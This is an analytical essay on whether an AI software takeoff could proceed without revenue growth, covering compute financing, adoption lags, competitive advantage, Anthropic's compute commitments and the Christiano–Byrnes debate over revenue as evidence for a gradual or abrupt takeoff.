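An AI company could probably go through a short software takeoff without revenue growth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. New data centers would open too late for a six-month takeoff, so it would run on chips ordered before it began.

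Investors and large technology companies pay for much of this capacity ahead of sales. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. These plans total about four times Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate in October, although not all of the spending is for AI.

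AI companies would still have to pay their bills. Amodei told Patel that they don't use all their compute for training because without revenue they couldn't raise money or sign deals for the next year's compute. But existing revenue covers most of their costs. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept losing money at their third-quarter rates, they would need about $23 billion over six months from savings, lenders or investors. They could probably raise that much if investors could see AI improving very quickly, unless a market crash or a sudden loss of customers came first.

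A company could still use extra revenue during a takeoff to rent chips from other firms. This would speed up its research, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips in the world. A company could also move its own chips from serving customers to research. In Amodei's simplified example, that would double its research compute but cost it $150 billion a year in revenue. Amodei doubted the trade was worthwhile, because each extra dollar of training compute brings a smaller improvement than the last.

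How much extra compute would help depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labor can replace compute. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI researchers can make up for fixed compute by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, research eventually stalls without more chips, however many AI researchers there are, unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves.

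The study's two models gave opposite answers. In the model that used total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so a software takeoff would be possible. In the model that used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute. The data can't show which model is right, because the study has only 27 observations and assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a figure based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

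If AI research needs many large experiments, new revenue matters a great deal because it helps pay for the chips. But AI companies would then have to wait for data centers and chip factories to be built, so the takeoff would probably last years. That would give their customers time to adopt AI and pay for some of the chips.

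## If revenue lags capability, who gains and how abrupt is the takeoff?

Slow adoption hurts an AI company whose only advantage is a better model, because rivals can catch up before most customers buy the better model. It helps a company that already has the customers, but it can ruin a company that has ordered chips for customers who arrive a year late. AI companies' current revenue is moderate evidence that a takeoff will be gradual. Low revenue would be weaker evidence that it will be abrupt, because revenue can stay low while AI becomes steadily more capable.

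### Time for rivals to catch up

Suppose an AI company releases a model that can settle difficult insurance claims, and its rivals need six months to match it. A startup that can switch models in a week pays the leader's high price for almost six months. A large insurer needs a year to approve and test the model. By then it can choose between several equally good ones, and competition has pushed the price down toward the cost of running them, so the leader earns nothing extra from the insurer for having been first.

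Patel put a similar point to Amodei, arguing that an AI company's profit margin depends on how good the alternatives are and that advances in AI software spread unusually quickly. Amodei expects three or four companies to keep earning moderate profits, as in cloud computing, because entering the business is so expensive and the models have different strengths. He acknowledged that this might change once AI can build new models itself.

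Customers may also wait longer if they expect AI to improve quickly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Faster expected progress can make waiting or piloting more attractive, depending on how much of that progress the firm's early system can use. Suppose the insurer can spend $3 million on redesigning its work around today's AI and save $2 million a year. If a much better model in six months would need a new redesign, starting now would save only $1 million before the $3 million redesign became obsolete. If the same redesign would work with the new model, the insurer should start now. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that some firms could slow adoption just as a takeoff approaches.

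### The advantage of existing customers

An established supplier already has the insurer's approval, and switching to another would be costly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a customer would have to rebuild, such as permissions, connections to other software, and tests designed around one model's behavior. It also cites an estimate that moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. It interprets this sum as the extra that customers pay for reliability, integration and not having to move. But some customers may stay because they find the open models worse at their work.

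Customers also learn how to get good results from a particular model, which makes staying with its developer cheaper than leaving, even without a switching fee. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls this "learning-based lock-in."

Slow business adoption protects established AI suppliers more from newcomers than from each other. According to *The Deployment Wall* (2026), about 79 percent of Anthropic's business customers also pay OpenAI. Those customers have probably approved both companies already, so they can move some kinds of work quickly if one company's model falls behind. Microsoft has a different advantage, because many firms already manage employee logins with its software and could add its AI to the same system.

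### When does a lead last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models two competing blocs of countries to see when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. If chips are plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself, the lead grows when:

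learning from use × extra use due to better AI > speed at which the quality gap closes × speed at which the gap in use closes

The next table applies this condition to made-up numbers. All four are yearly rates.

| Adoption | Learning from use | Extra use due to better AI | Quality gap closes | Gap in use closes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 > 0.04, so the lead grows |
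| Slow to respond to better AI | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 < 0.04, so the lead shrinks |
| Slow to respond, and followers also slow to catch up | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 > 0.02, so the lead grows |

Slow adoption can therefore help the follower if it mainly delays the benefits of having better AI, or the leader if it also keeps the follower from catching up in AI use.

AI that improves itself matters much more than either effect. It widens the quality gap without any help from customers, so the lead usually grows even if adoption is slow. Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and 96 percent of those extreme cases involved self-improving AI. In nearly all the other extreme cases, the leader pulled ahead by spending its income on more hardware. Slow adoption would weaken that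 route most, because the leader has to earn the income before spending it.

Sytsma also compared economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity with ones where it responds slowly. Slow investment mostly delayed the leader's dominance. It cut the share of extreme outcomes from 54 to 47 percent but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. About five-eighths of the simulations assumed self-improving AI from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. The model also assumes AI can do all human work, and it covers countries rather than companies. An AI company's customers and researchers can leave for a rival much more easily than a country's factories can. Even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years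 on average to appear, so we can't use the model to predict who would be ahead after six months.

In a software takeoff, the leader's research doesn't depend on customers, so slow adoption doesn't by itself help rivals catch up in research. It does give them time to compete for customers.

### Paying for chips before the revenue arrives

AI companies order computing power a year or two ahead. Amodei told Patel that a company planning for tenfold yearly growth would go bankrupt if that growth came a year late, or if revenue grew only fivefold. He also suggested that some competitors had not worked out the risks they were taking.

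A year's delay in adoption costs a company more the faster it expects to grow. In each row of the next table, a company earns $100 billion this year and orders computing power for next year that will cost 60 percent of the revenue it expects that year. If adoption is a year late, revenue stays at $100 billion. The table leaves out all other costs.

| Expected growth | Expected revenue | Cost of computing | Left over if revenue is on time | Left over if revenue is a year late |
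|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | $120 billion | $72 billion | $48 billion | $28 billion |
| 2-fold | $200 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion | −$20 billion |
| 3-fold | $300 billion | $180 billion | $120 billion | −$80 billion |
| 10-fold | $1 trillion | $600 billion | $400 billion | −$500 billion |

A company that expects revenue to triple could order just enough chips for it to double. If revenue came a year late, the company would lose $20 billion instead of $80 billion. But if revenue did triple, the company would have enough chips to serve only $200 billion of the $300 billion in demand. It would have to turn customers away, take chips from research or rent more at short notice.

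Anthropic plans cautiously. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expects it to beat about nine times out of ten.

This caution also costs money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity ordered years ahead. If the premium was 50 percent, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion by ordering early. This spending and the matched donations were the main reasons Anthropic gave for going from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

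### Could Anthropic's commitments ruin it?

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes notes that some agreements require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that Anthropic largely couldn't cancel the deals in an earlier count, which covered six partners.

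Customers have promised far less in return. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and that it offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

The payments due by September 2027 are smaller than Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion. From October 2027 through December 2030, payments average about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would be about $118 billion short over those 39 months, before paying its staff or anyone else. But if revenue kept growing at its recent pace for one more year, it would reach about $194 billion a year, well above the average annual payment.

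Anthropic also has a financial cushion, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). A one-year delay in adoption probably wouldn't ruin it at its present commitments. A delay of several years or a price war could, and the danger will increase if the company orders much more in expectation of a takeoff.

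Companies with other large sources of income could survive a longer delay in AI revenue. Google, for example, can pay for AI with its advertising profits. If an independent AI company failed, the owners of the data centers it rented could rent the chips to its competitors. Its failure might therefore change who led a takeoff without doing much to stop it.

### Idle chips could speed up a takeoff

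Amodei pointed out to Patel that a company that overestimates demand ends up with plenty of chips for research. If customers in his simplified example used only half of the chips meant for them, revenue would fall from $150 billion to $75 billion a year, and the company would lose $25 billion instead of earning $50 billion. But it could use $75 billion worth of chips for research instead of $50 billion.

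If an AI company has enough cash to last six months, slow customer adoption could speed up a short takeoff by freeing chips for research. The effect may be small, because extra research chips bring diminishing returns. A longer delay would slow the takeoff, because investors would stop paying for new chips.

### Is large revenue evidence for a gradual takeoff?

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI revenue can help settle how abrupt a takeoff will be. People who expect a gradual takeoff think AI revenue will reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI makes economic growth explosive, while those who expect an abrupt one think explosive growth could begin when AI has had much less effect on the economy.

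Christiano made the abrupt view more precise by supposing that the takeoff could begin at any annual revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. When revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have passed. Someone who expected a gradual takeoff was sure this would happen, while someone who expected an abrupt one gave it a two-thirds chance. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds of a gradual takeoff over an abrupt one by 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5.

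| AI revenue per year | Tenfold steps passed | Share of the range used up | Shift toward a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| $10 billion | 3 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 4 | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $150 billion | 4.2 | 70% | 3.3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 5 | 83% | 6 to 1 |

Revenue of $150 billion, roughly where Anthropic and OpenAI are heading by the end of 2026, should raise a 50 percent estimate of the chance of a gradual takeoff to about 77 percent, and a 25 percent estimate to about 52 percent.

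Christiano estimated revenue at about $1 billion in 2023 and thought it was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, if not sooner. The two companies' combined run rate was already $30 billion at the start of 2026.

### Byrnes's reply and Christiano's answer

Steven Byrnes, who expected an abrupt takeoff, replied that this view implies nothing about language model revenue. He thought the AI that causes the takeoff would work differently from language models, so sales of today's models had no bearing on when it would arrive. He compared Christiano's method to using the conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law implies nothing about the half-life, and it would be a mistake to treat that as a prediction that all half-lives are equally likely.

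Byrnes also thought the first $1 billion of AI revenue shouldn't count as evidence for either view, because everyone should have expected AI to earn at least that much without a takeoff. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using crude machine translation in the 1990s.

Christiano answered that anyone who predicts an abrupt takeoff also predicts that weaker AI won't transform the economy first. He argued that if language models earned tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff would be gradual even if another kind of AI later went further. Byrnes therefore had to expect language models' revenue to stop growing at some level, and Christiano asked for a principled reason why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He accepted that someone could avoid this question by expecting more powerful AI to arrive before weaker AI had time to earn much.

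Christiano is right that the abrupt view implies some limit on earlier revenue. But the size of the shift depends on the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely, and Byrnes is right that the view doesn't imply this. Christiano was also willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion.

| Range in which an abrupt takeoff is equally likely at each step | Share used up at $150 billion | Shift toward a gradual takeoff |
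|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 70% | 3.3 to 1 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 60% | 2.5 to 1 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 54% | 2.2 to 1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 0% | None |

The evidence is therefore moderate at best. It is strongest against the view that language models would remain a small business, and it is no evidence against the view of someone who always expected them to earn a trillion dollars first.

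### What slow adoption does to this evidence

Christiano's test uses revenue to measure AI's effect on the economy, and that effect can be far smaller than AI's capabilities would allow. Suppose AI improves steadily for five years, until it could earn $10 trillion a year. If firms are using it for only 3 percent of the work it could do, revenue is $300 billion when explosive growth begins. The takeoff is abrupt by Christiano's measure, even though AI improved gradually. Low revenue at the start of a takeoff could therefore mean either that AI had improved suddenly or that firms had been slow to use it.

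The lag also means that today's revenue may understate the case for gradual progress. If revenue would triple from $150 billion just from firms catching up with current models, those models could already earn $450 billion. On the original range, the shift would then be about 4.5 to 1 instead of 3.3 to 1. But some current revenue comes from trials that firms may abandon, so the correction could be smaller.

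Revenue will be even less informative if AI companies keep their best models for their own research. Christiano suggested that the cost of AI might be a better measure in such cases, because it covers the AI that large companies use themselves.

For people outside the AI companies, a takeoff could feel abrupt even if AI had improved gradually. Byrnes gave two reasons why people care whether a takeoff is gradual or abrupt. In a gradual takeoff, smaller failures might come first and resemble the most dangerous ones, and the world might change so much beforehand that today's plans would no longer fit. Both effects depend on people using the AI. A bank that is still waiting to approve a model can't learn from the model's mistakes, and a government may see little reason to prepare while most firms hardly use AI.
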